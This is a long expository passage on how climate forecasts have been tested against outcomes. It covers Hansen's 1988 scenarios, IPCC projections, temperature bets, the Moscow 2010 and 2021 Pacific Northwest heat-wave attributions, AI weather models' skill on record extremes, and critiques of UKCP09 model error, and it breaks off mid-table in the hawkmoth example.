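Checking Hansen's 1988 model, which also produced the coloured-die forecast, requires separating wrong guesses about emissions from wrong physics. Hansen's group ran the model with three scenarios. Emissions kept growing fast in scenario A, while drastic cuts kept the forcing roughly constant after 2000 in scenario C. The group considered scenario B, the middle path, "perhaps the most plausible".

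Scenario B, which critics have often cited as a failure of climate modelling, warmed about 54% more than the Earth did between 1988 and 2017, partly because its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Carbon dioxide rose much as the scenario assumed, but methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases, rose more slowly.

Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing. By this rough estimate, about half of the overshoot came from the guess about gases and half from the model's response. The 21% error is within the measurement uncertainty, so scenario B passes the second test.

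In the IPCC's 1990 projection, forcing grew 55% faster than it actually did. The projection's score of 0.63 implies that it overestimated warming by roughly 37%, but its warming per unit of forcing was close to what was observed.

The second test can also mislead. The model's ocean was still responding to earlier forcing when scenario C's forcing levelled off, so the model kept warming. Dividing that warming by a very small increase in forcing gives a ratio that is far too high, so scenario C fails the test even though it comes from the same model as the other two.

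Which test matters depends on what the forecast is for. A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know how much warming a given forcing causes, and the 1988 model did fairly well on that question. An engineer who used scenario B in 1988 to plan for 2017 temperatures would have planned for too much heat, whatever the source of the error.

The evaluation stops in 2017. The Earth has warmed faster since about 2012, so repeating the test now would probably raise the scores of projections that were too warm and lower the scores of those that were too cool.

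### Sea level

Two evaluations from 2025 and 2026 did the same for sea level. Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf of Tulane University compared 30 years of satellite measurements with a projection the IPCC published in 1996, when those measurements had barely begun. According to the university's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025), the IPCC's most likely figure was a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years, and the sea rose 9 cm.

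The same projection underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the projected total was only about 1 cm too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions by more than 1 cm, so part of the agreement came from errors that cancelled. Scientists in 1996 knew little about how warm ocean water can melt the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and ice from Greenland has also reached the sea faster than they expected. The ice sheet error will matter more if the ice sheets supply a growing share of the rise.

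Camargo (2026), in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, checked the projections region by region. After a statistical filter removed most of the internal variability from the satellite record, the observations fell within the projections' 90% range over 96% of the ocean's area. The ranges were therefore wide enough, but observations easily fall within wide ranges, and neighbouring stretches of ocean are not independent tests. The projections were too high in some regions and too low in others, and they tended to overestimate the rise from water added to the ocean.

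### The forecasters' audit

In *Global Warming*, Green and Armstrong (2007), who study forecasting, checked the IPCC's 2007 report against 140 principles that their field had drawn up for making good forecasts. They found enough information to judge the report on 89 of them and concluded that the IPCC had violated 72.

Their case rests on several findings from other fields:

- Experts forecast badly when they rely on judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 forecasts from 284 professionals who commented on politics and economics. They barely outperformed non-experts, and neither group did well against simple rules.
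- Agreement among experts is weakly related to accuracy, especially when they work together, as the IPCC's scientists do.
- Complicated models tend to fit past data well and forecast poorly, because their errors multiply.
- When a situation is uncertain, a forecast should stay close to no change.

Green and Armstrong regarded climate models as their makers' opinions in mathematical form. They argued that the models would all give the same answer if they contained only established physics. They concluded that a forecast of warming has "no more credence than saying that it will get colder".

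Gavin Schmidt of NASA replied within weeks in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast* (2007), which is mostly mockery but has a substantive point. Green and Armstrong had marked the IPCC down for not testing models on data that the modellers hadn't already used. Schmidt answered that modellers ran such tests all the time, and cited the Pinatubo forecast, Hansen's early projections and simulations of ancient climates. He added that climate models do not extrapolate from the temperature record, so modellers did not need to hold part of it back for testing.

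The audit is right about agreement between models, since the IPCC had itself noted in 2001 that modelling groups do not work independently. Its argument from disagreement is overstated. Models differ in the size of *λ*, and so in how much they warm, but they all warm when carbon dioxide rises. Tetlock's professionals also had no law like the conservation of energy to rely on when they forecast elections.

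The no-change rule is easier to check. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, applied it to the temperature record from 1850 to 2007 and found average errors of only 0.18 °C at 20 years and 0.24 °C at 50. They argued that a better forecast could improve little on errors this small. They also applied the IPCC's rate of 0.03 °C per year to the years from 1851 to 1975, where it did far worse than no change. But the IPCC projected that rate for a world with rapidly growing emissions, and carbon dioxide rose by only about a sixth over those years, so it should fail for that period.

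No-change forecasts have become less accurate as the forcing has grown. Fildes and Kourentzes found that their average error 20 years ahead was 0.20 °C for forecasts of the years 1958–2007, 0.27 °C for 1978–2007 and 0.39 °C for 2002–2007. The line that Hausfather fitted to recent temperatures rises by almost 0.6 °C between 2005 and 2025, so a no-change forecast made in 2005 for 2025 would have been wrong by about three times the average error that Green, Armstrong and Soon had found.

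### Statistical methods against a climate model

Fildes and Kourentzes, who are also forecasting researchers, thought the case for the no-change rule weak over 10 to 20 years. They compared it with other statistical methods and with forecasts from the Hadley Centre, the British government's climate research centre. Its system started each forecast from the observed state of the air and ocean, so the forecasts were partly predictions of the first kind. Holt's method, in the table, extends the recent trend. The neural network learned from past temperatures and carbon dioxide emissions. The figures are average errors in °C, and the years are those the forecasts were for:

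| Method | 1–4 years ahead (1983–2005) | 10 years ahead (1992–2007) | 20 years ahead (1978–2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.116 | 0.202 | 0.273 |
| Holt's method | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Neural network with emissions | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.131 |
| Hadley Centre model | 0.067 | 0.127 | none available |

The climate model was the most accurate over the first four years, but the trend and the neural network were more accurate at ten years. The model also tended to forecast too much warming. Combining its forecasts with Holt's reduced the ten-year error by 18%, though Fildes and Kourentzes worked out the best weighting after seeing the results.

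Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on "Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change"*, welcomed the effort but doubted that the results were robust. The 16 ten-year forecasts in the comparison overlap so much that they cover only two or three independent decades. The ranking of methods also changes with the period. Holt's method was among the best at ten years, but at 20 years, over the longer sample, it did worse than a forecast of no change because the trend in the middle of the century kept changing. Keenlyside added that a test of ten-year forecasts does not necessarily apply to century-long projections, since ocean cycles dominate over a decade and greenhouse gases over a century.

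Fildes and Kourentzes also published forecasts from 2007 to 2027. Holt's method, a simple trend, gave a warming of 0.51 °C, and the neural network with emissions gave 0.35 °C. A second neural network, which used only past temperatures, forecast a cooling of 0.35 °C. Hausfather's fitted line rises by 0.55 °C between 2007 and 2025, so Holt's method came closest. The IPCC's projection of about 0.18 °C per decade was too low over these years. The second neural network was furthest off, although it had beaten the climate model in the ten-year test, so good results in a short test were a poor guide to which statistical method would keep working.

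### Betting on the temperature

Several people on both sides of the climate debate have bet money on their forecasts. In 1989 Hugh Ellsaesser, a sceptical scientist, bet Hansen $100 that there would be no new global temperature record within three years. The record was broken in 1990 and Ellsaesser paid, according to Schmidt's (2021) review of such bets, *Don't climate bet against the house*.

The largest bet was for $10,000. James Annan, the British climate modeller who wrote about chaos with Connolley, made it in 2005 with two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev. Annan would win if 2012–2017 was warmer than 1998–2003 in the American government's temperature record, as DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) explains. He won easily, but the physicists did not pay. E&E News's *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*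 reports that, according to Annan, Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet with a stake of $100,000.

How strongly Annan's win supports steady warming depends on the alternative. With warming of 0.2 °C per decade, the later six years should be 0.28 °C warmer than the earlier six. The chance error in that difference is about 0.1 °C if half of each year's anomaly carries over to the next, so Annan had a better than 99% chance of winning. With no trend, he would still have won half the time. Someone who thought steady warming and no trend equally likely should therefore be only about 67% confident of warming after learning who won. The win is much stronger evidence against the cooling that the physicists had bet on than against no trend. The bet used only the direction of the temperature difference, but its size is more informative.

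The blogger Pierre Gosselin and his readers also lost a bet that 2011–2020 would be no warmer than 2001–2010. Roger Cohen, a retired Exxon-Mobil executive, offered to bet $5,000 in 2008 that 2017 would be cooler than 2007, and HuffPost reports that he conceded early. Also in 2008, Keenlyside and colleagues forecast a temporary pause in global warming by starting a climate model from observed ocean conditions. RealClimate's writers offered them a bet against the forecast, which they declined. Schmidt writes that RealClimate would have won easily.

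Annan lost a bet over a shorter period. According to a reader's comment under Schmidt's article, he bet £100 in 2008 that at least one year from 2008 to 2011 would be warmer than 1998 in the British temperature record. The warmest, 2010, fell 0.07 °C short. The reader notes that Annan would have won with a different dataset.

Armstrong proposed the best-known bet to former US vice president Al Gore in 2007. Armstrong would forecast no change in temperature for ten years, and Gore could choose any climate model's forecast. Gore declined, so Armstrong ran the contest without him. He explains in Wharton Magazine that he used warming of 3 °C per century as Gore's position. He told Econlib (2007) that the bet was about the size of the errors, not the direction of the change. According to Fox News, the no-change forecast was closer in more months over 2008–2017, but the warming forecast was closer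 in the last two years.

This contest could hardly distinguish the two positions. Each month, the forecast closer to a satellite measurement of the lower atmosphere's temperature won. After five years the warming forecast was 0.15 °C and Armstrong's was no change, so the warming forecast won any month above 0.075 °C. An Earth warming at 0.2 °C per decade, which Schmidt says is closer to what the IPCC had projected, would by then have warmed by 0.10 °C. If single months scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the warming forecast would win only about 55% of such months. Armstrong could therefore come out ahead even if the Earth was warming about as fast as the IPCC expected. Schmidt adds that by 2020 the satellite trend since 2007 had passed 0.3 °C per decade.

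### Where one history is enough

The projections have done worse on regional detail. Keenlyside compared the average of 21 models with the observed map. Over a century, the models reproduced the broad pattern, with more warming over land and at high latitudes. Over the most recent 30 years, they missed much of the pattern, which looked like the natural swings of the oceans. Averaging many runs removes such swings, so this mismatch was expected. The cooling of the eastern tropical Pacific relative to the west is harder to explain this way, because hardly any individual run reproduces it.

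Koutsoyiannis and colleagues tested models against rain and temperature at single places. The models that captured the seasons did badly both from year to year and over 30-year averages. The 30-year failure is more serious for anyone using the models to plan for one town. The results for rain are better over broad bands of latitude. A *New Scientist* report on a 2007 study in *Nature*, quoted by a reader under Schmidt's reply to Green and Armstrong, describes 92 simulations whose average agreed with the direction of the twentieth century's rainfall changes, although the observed changes were much larger.

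We have only one record of the Earth's climate, and how well it can test a forecast depends on how widely the possible histories differ. Global temperature histories differ little. With yearly scatter of 0.1 °C and the usual carryover from one year to the next, the chance error in a 30-year trend is about 0.04 °C per decade. If the Earth warms at 0.2 °C per decade, one such record is enough to reject a forecast of no change, which lies five standard errors away. It would also count strongly against a model that warms at 0.3 °C per decade, but it couldn't distinguish 0.2 from 0.24 °C per decade. For Seattle's winters, the 40-run forecast has such a wide range that almost any outcome would be compatible with it.

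The one climate history we have is least useful for checking the spread of a forecast distribution, because that check needs dozens of independent outcomes. Daily weather forecasts can be checked against that many within a few months, but a 30-year global trend provides only one every 30 years.

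## Studies of single extreme events

A single heat wave is one outcome, so it can't confirm or refute a forecast of odds. But event attribution studies can estimate how likely the heat wave was when it happened, and how likely it would have been without human influence on the climate.

### How event attribution works

Analysts first define the event as a threshold, such as a July at least 5 °C warmer than normal in a given region. They then estimate *p*₁, the chance that a year crosses the threshold in today's climate, and *p*₀, the chance in a climate without human forcing. The estimates come from large ensembles of simulations with and without the forcing, or from a probability curve that is fitted to past temperatures and shifts as the globe warms. Analysts usually report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ and the fraction of attributable risk, 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁.

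For a six on Grumbine's taped die, *p*₁ is 1/3 and *p*₀ is 1/6, so the ratio is 2 and the fraction is 1/2. In 600 rolls, the die gives about 200 sixes instead of 100. A player could check which sixes landed on the taped face, but heat waves have no such mark. For heat waves, a fraction of 1/2 means that half of those above the threshold would not have happened without the forcing, not that the forcing supplied half the heat in any one of them.

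The answer also depends on the threshold, because shifting a bell curve changes the odds most, proportionally, in its tail. A shift of 0.5σ gives a ratio of 2.9 and a fraction of 66% for summers beyond the old 2σ mark, and a ratio of 4.6 and a fraction of 78% for summers beyond the old 3σ mark. A ratio therefore means little unless the analysts say which event it refers to.

### Moscow, July 2010

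In July 2010 an area of high pressure stalled over western Russia, a situation meteorologists call blocking, and the month was more than 5 °C warmer than normal. The heat wave killed 55,000 people and caused $15 billion in damage, according to the American Geophysical Union's 2012 press release *Russian heat wave had both manmade and natural causes*. Two studies published in 2011 seemed to disagree about the cause.

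In *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, Dole, Hoerling and colleagues (2011) found no July warming in the affected region between 1880 and 2009. They then ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide of July 2010, and compared the results with runs under average conditions for 1971–2000. On average, the 2010 conditions produced a change that was far weaker than the real heat wave and didn't resemble it, although some single runs produced similar blocking by chance.

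Real forecasts suggested the same thing. Those that started in early June 2010 showed no raised chance of blocking in July. Those that started at the end of June, when the high was already in place, predicted that it would last roughly twice as long as usual. Dole and colleagues concluded that the heat wave was mainly natural, though they thought the region might be about to enter a period in which the odds of such heat would rise quickly.

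In *The Moscow Warming Hole*, Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou (2011) explain how they reached the opposite conclusion by estimating how often Moscow should set a July heat record of any size. They drew a smooth curve through the city's July temperatures since 1880, then generated 100,000 simulated series by adding random scatter like that in the data. In an unchanging climate, the chance that the *n*th year sets a record is 1/*n*, because each of the *n* years is equally likely to be the hottest. Over the last ten years of a 130-year series, these chances add up to about 0.08 expected records. Warming since about 1980 made the expected number five times as large. One record in five would therefore have occurred anyway, so they put the probability that the 2010 record was due to warming at 80%.

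The dispute was partly about data. Rahmstorf and Coumou objected that Dole's group had used temperatures corrected for Moscow's growth. The correction lowered the trend by 1.8 °C in every month, although the city's buildings warm the air mostly in winter. NOAA's *Ongoing Scientific Assessment of the 2010 Western Russia Heatwave* (2011) replied that every dataset showed the wider region warming since 1979, at 0.20 to 0.49 °C per decade. It added that similar 30-year warmings had occurred early in the twentieth century, and that July temperatures there vary too much to be confident that the underlying climate had changed.

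The studies of the 2010 Russian heat wave disagreed mainly because they addressed different questions, one about its size and the other about its probability. Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, ran an atmospheric model on volunteers' computers, with about 1,600 runs for the 1960s and 1,200 for the 2000s. In the model, heat like that of July 2010 came once in 99 years in the 1960s (*p*₀ = 1.0%) and once in 33 years in the 2000s (*p*₁ = 3.0%), so the probability ratio is 3 and the attributable fraction is two-thirds. But a once-in-33-years heat wave was only 1 °C hotter in the 2000s than in the 1960s, while July 2010 was more than 5 °C above the 1960s average. Warming therefore explains less than a fifth of the heat wave's size and about two-thirds of its probability.

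A bell curve shows how both can be true. A 1-in-99 event lies 2.32σ above the average and a 1-in-33 event 1.88σ above it, a difference of 0.44σ. If that difference is 1 °C, σ is a little over 2 °C, and the 1-in-99 event is just over 5 °C above average, as it was in Russia. So a shift of 1 °C is enough to triple the odds of a 5 °C anomaly.

Otto and colleagues call their numbers illustrative because the model ran 3 °C too hot and they had to correct it. The 1960s are also only a rough substitute for a climate without human forcing. They separately estimated the return time from observations, at about 250 years with the recent trend and 1,000 years without it. This ratio of 4 is close to the model's 3, although the two estimates of the present-day odds differ almost eightfold. They add that the region covers less than 1% of the world's land and attracted attention only because of the heat wave.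 A 1-in-250-year event should occur somewhere on Earth every few years.

Which of the two answers is more useful depends on the purpose. A city deciding how hot a July its hospitals must withstand needs the magnitude, and 1 °C changes that only a little. An insurer that pays for failed harvests needs the frequency, and three times as many claims is a large change.

### Western North America, June 2021

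In late June 2021, Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record and 4.6 °C above the town's previous high. The heat wave caused between several hundred and more than a thousand excess deaths, according to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026). Averaged over the region, the daily high peaked at 39.5 °C on 29 June. Summer highs over the previous decade had averaged 23.4 °C with a standard deviation of 4.5 °C, so *The 2021 western North America heat wave among the most extreme events* puts the peak 3.6 standard deviations above that average.

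To estimate the odds of such a day, statisticians usually take the hottest day of each year and fit a generalised extreme value distribution, a curve designed for yearly maximums. The curve has three adjustable numbers, a location that sets its position, a scale that sets its width, and a shape that sets how its upper end behaves. If the shape is negative, as it often is for heat, the curve stops at a maximum equal to the location plus the ratio of the scale to the absolute value of the shape.

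Suppose a town's curve has a location of 35 °C and a scale of 2 °C. Here are the results for two shapes:

| | Shape −0.4 | Shape −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest day expected once in 20 years | 38.5 °C | 39.2 °C |
| Highest possible temperature | 40 °C | 43 °C |
| Chance of a 41 °C day in a given year | zero | 0.4% |

The two curves are very hard to tell apart with a few decades of records because they differ by only 0.7 °C for a 20-year event. But a 41 °C day is impossible under one and happens about once in 250 years under the other.

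This problem arose with the June 2021 heatwave in western North America. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) reports that in two attribution studies, the curve fitted to station data from before 2021 ended below the hottest temperatures of that June. The estimated probability of those temperatures was therefore zero, so a ratio of two probabilities made no sense.

In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) assumed that the 2021 heat belonged to the same distribution as earlier heat waves and included it when fitting that distribution. They estimated a return time on the order of 1,000 years in the present climate. Combining observations with climate models, they estimated that such an event would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming, and that this warming made the heat wave about 2 °C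 hotter. Another group estimated that human-caused warming added about 1 °C.

Including the event in the data makes such heat look more common than it is, because the event is what prompted the study, but leaving it out makes the event look impossible. The choice greatly changes the estimated odds, but the two estimates of how much warming added to the temperature differ by only 1 °C. The peak was about 16 °C above the average summer high, so by either estimate this heat wave, like Moscow's, was mostly natural in size.

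### A rare roll or an unknown face?

The heat of 2021 may have been a rare event from a known distribution, in which case existing methods need only better estimates of the tail. If it was instead a kind of event that nobody knew was possible, forecasts of extremes elsewhere might also be leaving out possible events.

*Extremes on Rewind* lists the weather conditions behind the 2021 heat wave: a strong ridge of high pressure, clear skies near the summer solstice, sinking air, and winds from the land that kept the cool sea air away. Earlier heat waves in the region formed under the same conditions, but several of these were much stronger in 2021, and the pressure and temperature a few kilometres up broke records.

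Climate models can also produce such heat. In 50 runs of a Canadian model for 2015–2024, the equivalent event was a day of 40.1 °C, and the hottest day reached 41.9 °C. About 0.02% of simulated summer days were at least as extreme as the one in 2021. The model's summers vary too much, however, which weakens this evidence. Its daily highs have a standard deviation of 5.1 °C, against 4.6 °C in the observed record, and all 50 runs vary more than the record does. *Explaining the unexplainable* describes another model study in which heat more than 4.5σ above average occurred only about once in 100,000 years.

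The 100,000-year figure is hard to believe if it applies everywhere. The study of the most extreme events divided the land outside Antarctica into roughly 270 regions of about half a million square kilometres each. If each region has a given heat wave once in 1,000 years on average, one will happen somewhere about every four years. If the average is once in 100,000 years, one will happen somewhere only about every four centuries. The study found eight heat extremes since 1968 that passed 4σ relative to the preceding decade in at least one of two datasets, or about one every seven years. They include southern Brazil in 1985 and Southeast Asia in 1998, which attracted much less attention. The comparison is rough because 4σ events are rarer in some climates than in others, but it suggests that extremes on this scale occur regularly somewhere in the world.

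The evidence therefore favours a rare roll of the dice. Seventy summers in one region were too few to show how hot it could get, but the curve fitted to them still gave a firm upper limit. The same problem affects places that haven't yet had an extreme heat wave. *The most at-risk regions in the world for high-impact heatwaves* warns that they may have been lucky, and that regions often prepare only for events as extreme as those they have already experienced.

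### Records broken by wide margins

A month after the heat wave, Fischer, Sippel and Knutti (2021) published *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes*, a study of similar events in climate models. They counted weeks of heat that beat the previous record by at least three standard deviations. Without warming, such weeks would be nearly impossible. Under high emissions, they were two to seven times as likely in the models in 2021–2050 as in 1991–2020, and three to 21 times as likely in 2051–2080. In the later period, one would occur somewhere in the northern middle latitudes about every 6 to 37 years.

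The most important result is that the odds of breaking a record by a wide margin depend on how fast the world is warming and hardly at all on how warm it already is. In a steady climate, records become harder to break because each is the highest value from a growing number of years. Warming shifts the whole temperature distribution towards the old record and past it. Suppose a town's record is 40 years old and the standard deviation of its hottest week is 2 °C. If the town warms by 0.5 °C per decade, the distribution has shifted by 1σ since the record, so beating it by 3σ is now as likely as beating it by 2σ was then. At 0.1 °C per decade, the distribution has shifted by only 0.2σ, so the same margin is as likely as 2.8σ was then.

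If warming stopped, records would catch up with the hotter climate, and it would again be rare to break them by wide margins. Heat waves above any fixed temperature would stay as common as they had become, so the attribution ratio for a fixed threshold would stay high. The number of records broken by wide margins may matter more for deaths, because people prepare for what they remember. Since that number depends on the rate of warming, the faster warming since about 2012, if it continues, raises the odds of events like that of 2021 by more than the total warming alone would imply.

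### Can a model trained on the past forecast a record?

Like a fitted curve, AI weather models learn from past weather and might have a ceiling. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES, ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds at each place on the map for each calendar month over 1979–2017, then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same events at neighbouring places.

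Over the year, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, but HRES forecast the records more accurately at almost every lead time. The AI forecasts were usually too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang, quoted in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, said the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". Conference slides by Zhang and colleagues list the 2021 heat wave among the events that AI models forecast less well.

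Several groups replied that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in the test give a single number and are trained to minimize its squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 41 °C, and tomorrow has a 70% chance of 38 °C and a 30% chance of 43 °C. The forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is 39.5 °C. When 43 °C arrives, this forecast is 3.5 °C too low, even though it is based on exactly the right odds. On record days, such forecasts will always be too low, and the shortfall grows with the size of the record. HRES simulates a single possible history, so it sometimes reaches 43 °C.

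Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They also tested the models on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, passed the old record, and HRES still did better. But the result of that check is still an average rather than a probability.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used one statistical method to convert the same models' single forecasts into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. The conversion used the same data as the test, so the scores measure how much information the forecasts contain, which may be more than a forecaster could extract in advance.

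Two studies from October 2026 avoided the conversion by testing AI models that produce an ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if it wasn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for heat records was 24% better than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every run in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

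A standard statistical correction also cut ECMWF's misses to 9–16%, which means much of its problem was that its forecast spread was too narrow. The corrected forecasts still had worse Brier scores than the AI models.

The size of the AI advantage depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used the starting states of ECMWF's own forecasts, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. The ERA5 reconstruction contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the AI models' advantage was inconsistent. Against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 scored 10% better than ECMWF three days ahead, but even its ensemble missed about half of the records.

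*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's on heat and wind beyond the old records. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' errors were 18–34% smaller than ECMWF's for heat above the old record and 55–62% smaller for heat at least two standard deviations beyond it. The larger gain is weak evidence that the AI advantage grows as heat becomes more extreme. Only 28 cases in the whole year were that extreme, and much of the gain came from days without such heat, because ECMWF's ensemble forecast it about eight times too often when judged against ERA5. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than ECMWF. For wind, the AI advantage shrank or disappeared further beyond the record.

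These results rule out a general ceiling for temperature forecasts a few days ahead. They are much weaker evidence about an event like that of 2021, and both October studies cover a single year. Van Velthoven and colleagues also point out that a local record may not be outside the range of a global model's training data, because the same conditions may have occurred elsewhere.

An experiment with tropical cyclones supports that explanation. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strong cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from an AI model's training data, and the model could no longer forecast category 5 storms. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there. The model could apply what it learned from strong storms in other basins, but it couldn't extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

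A warmer climate is a harder test, because eventually the hottest places will resemble nowhere in the training data. Kochkov and colleagues (2024) reported that NeuralGCM, their hybrid of physics and machine learning, does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. Clark and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, had more success by training an emulator on a physics-based model's simulations with several levels of carbon dioxide. The emulator reproduced the patterns of warming and rainfall well, even at a carbon dioxide level missing from its training. But when they quadrupled the carbon dioxide abruptly, the emulated atmosphere reached its new state far too quickly and violated the conservation of energy.

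## Arguments about model error and abrupt change

Nobody has seen a summer in a world with twice the carbon dioxide, so the odds of different kinds of summer there come from climate models. Every model's equations differ from the real climate in ways that adjusting the model's parameters can't remove, a problem called structural model error. A critic can accept that a chaotic system has stable statistics, and that an ensemble accurately measures a model's statistics, and still object that the model's statistics may not match the Earth's.

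### Odds for a single town

The objection matters most where forecasts are most detailed. The 2009 UK climate projections (UKCP09) gave probabilities for local weather on a 25-km grid up to 2100. A planner could look up projections for the warmest day of summer or the wettest day of winter. Under a medium emissions scenario, the central estimate for central London was a 20–30% fall in summer rain.

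Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015), in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections*, explain how the Hadley Centre produced these figures. Its global model divided the atmosphere into boxes about 300 km wide. Clouds are much smaller than that, so the model represented them with adjustable numbers, or parameters, such as the speed at which ice falls out of a cloud. Nobody knows the best values, so experts chose the 31 parameters they thought mattered most and gave each a plausible range. Trying just a high and a low value of each, in every combination, would take more than two billion runs. The centre made 280 with a simplified version, whose ocean was a 50-metre layer without currents, and 17 with the full model.

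To fill the gaps, the team built an emulator, a statistical formula that estimates, with a margin of error, what the model would have produced at untried settings. They then gave more weight to settings that reproduced the observed climate better. Suppose one setting warms a region's summers by 3 °C and misses the observed climate by one standard deviation, while another warms them by 5 °C and misses by two. With bell-curve errors, the smaller miss is 4.5 times as likely. If both settings seemed equally plausible beforehand, their weights are 82% and 18%, and the weighted average forecast is 3.4 °C of warming.

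The correction for structural error came from 12 models built elsewhere. For each one, the team found the setting at which the Hadley Centre's model imitated it best and measured the remaining difference. They used these differences as a guide to how far the best version of their own model would be from the real climate. A larger allowance for error widens the forecast and changes the weights. If it doubles the standard deviation in the example, the misses become half a standard deviation and one standard deviation, the weights become 59% and 41%, and the average forecast rises to 3.8 °C.

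Finally, a regional model added detail down to 25 km. The simplified model gave only the eventual response to doubled carbon dioxide, so a scaling step spread the warming over the century.

### What twelve other models can't reveal

Frigg and colleagues mainly criticize the models for sharing errors. All of them make mountain ranges such as the Andes too low and too smooth, and none could simulate individual clouds. Even the best models of the time poorly simulated blocking, the stalled high pressure that caused Moscow's 2010 heatwave. If all 13 models make the same mistake, the differences between their results will not reveal it.

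The UKCP09 scientists knew this and described their allowance as a likely lower bound. Frigg and colleagues reply that the greater danger is a distribution in the wrong place, which widening it may not fix. They liken the method to predicting Mercury's orbit with several models based on Newton's laws. Comparing those models with one another won't reveal the effect of relativity.

They also cite a test of 53 versions of the simplified model against 32 features of the present climate. The average error was between five and eight standard deviations of the observations, and a few features were off by more than 20. These errors are less serious than they sound, because 20 standard deviations can be a small amount where the climate hardly varies, and a model with the wrong average may still predict a change in climate correctly. But the UKCP09 method assumes that the best version of the model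 is close to the real climate, and the test is evidence against that assumption.

Another problem is deciding what "equally plausible" means. UKCP09 treated all values in the middle 75% of each parameter's range as equally likely. Suppose ice falls out of clouds at between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. If every speed is equally likely, the chance that it falls more slowly than 1 metre per second is one in three. But a modeller could just as well describe the process by the time ice takes to fall one metre, which is also between 0.5 and 2 seconds. If every time is equally likely, the same chance is two in three.

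In tests, spreading the odds evenly over the whole range, or over a range 15% wider, changed the results only modestly. Neither change affects the odds as much as switching from speed to time can.

UKCP09 did little to measure variability due to chance. It showed three runs of the full model that differed only in their starting states. Even averaged over 30 years, two runs gave Birmingham increases of about 30% and the third just over 10%. The report said that its probabilities included this variability, but Frigg and colleagues could not find out how. The regional model could not correct the global model's errors either. An expert review of the project warned that such errors "cannot be compensated by any downscaling or statistical procedures".

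The three critics accept that the world is warming and that land will warm more than ocean. *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, a shorter version of their argument, adds that knowing roughly what is likely to happen may be enough to justify cutting emissions. But they reject using the detailed probabilities to design flood defences or school buildings, as UKCP09's worked examples did. Forecasters can check a 10% chance in a weather forecast against thousands of outcomes, and the critics' argument shows that a 10% chance in UKCP09 lacks that support. It doesn't show that any particular figure is wrong, and an engineer still has to choose some size for a drain.

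The next projections, published in 2018, kept the 25-km probabilities and the general method but used newer observations and newer models from other centres. They added 28 global simulations without probabilities, 15 from versions of a newer Hadley Centre model and 13 from elsewhere, and used finer regional models to add local detail to some of them. A planner can use these simulations to test whether a reservoir would cope with each of several possible futures, without relying on the probabilities. The probabilities are still open to the objection about shared errors.

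### The hawkmoth effect

A tiny error in the starting state ruins a forecast of the exact state, but forecasters can issue a probability forecast instead. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue more generally that a tiny error in the equations can ruin the probability forecast too, and that no comparable remedy exists. Erica Thompson, who works on climate models, named this the hawkmoth effect, after a less conspicuous relative of the butterfly.

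Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let *x* be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster uses the logistic map, which makes next week's value 4*x*(1 − *x*). The pond really follows a slightly different rule. If the forecaster's formula gives *y*, the true value is *y* − 0.02*y*(1 − *y*), which is their more complicated formula rearranged. The two never differ by more than 0.005 in a single week. Starting both at 0.3 gives:

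| Week | Forecaster's formula | Real pond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
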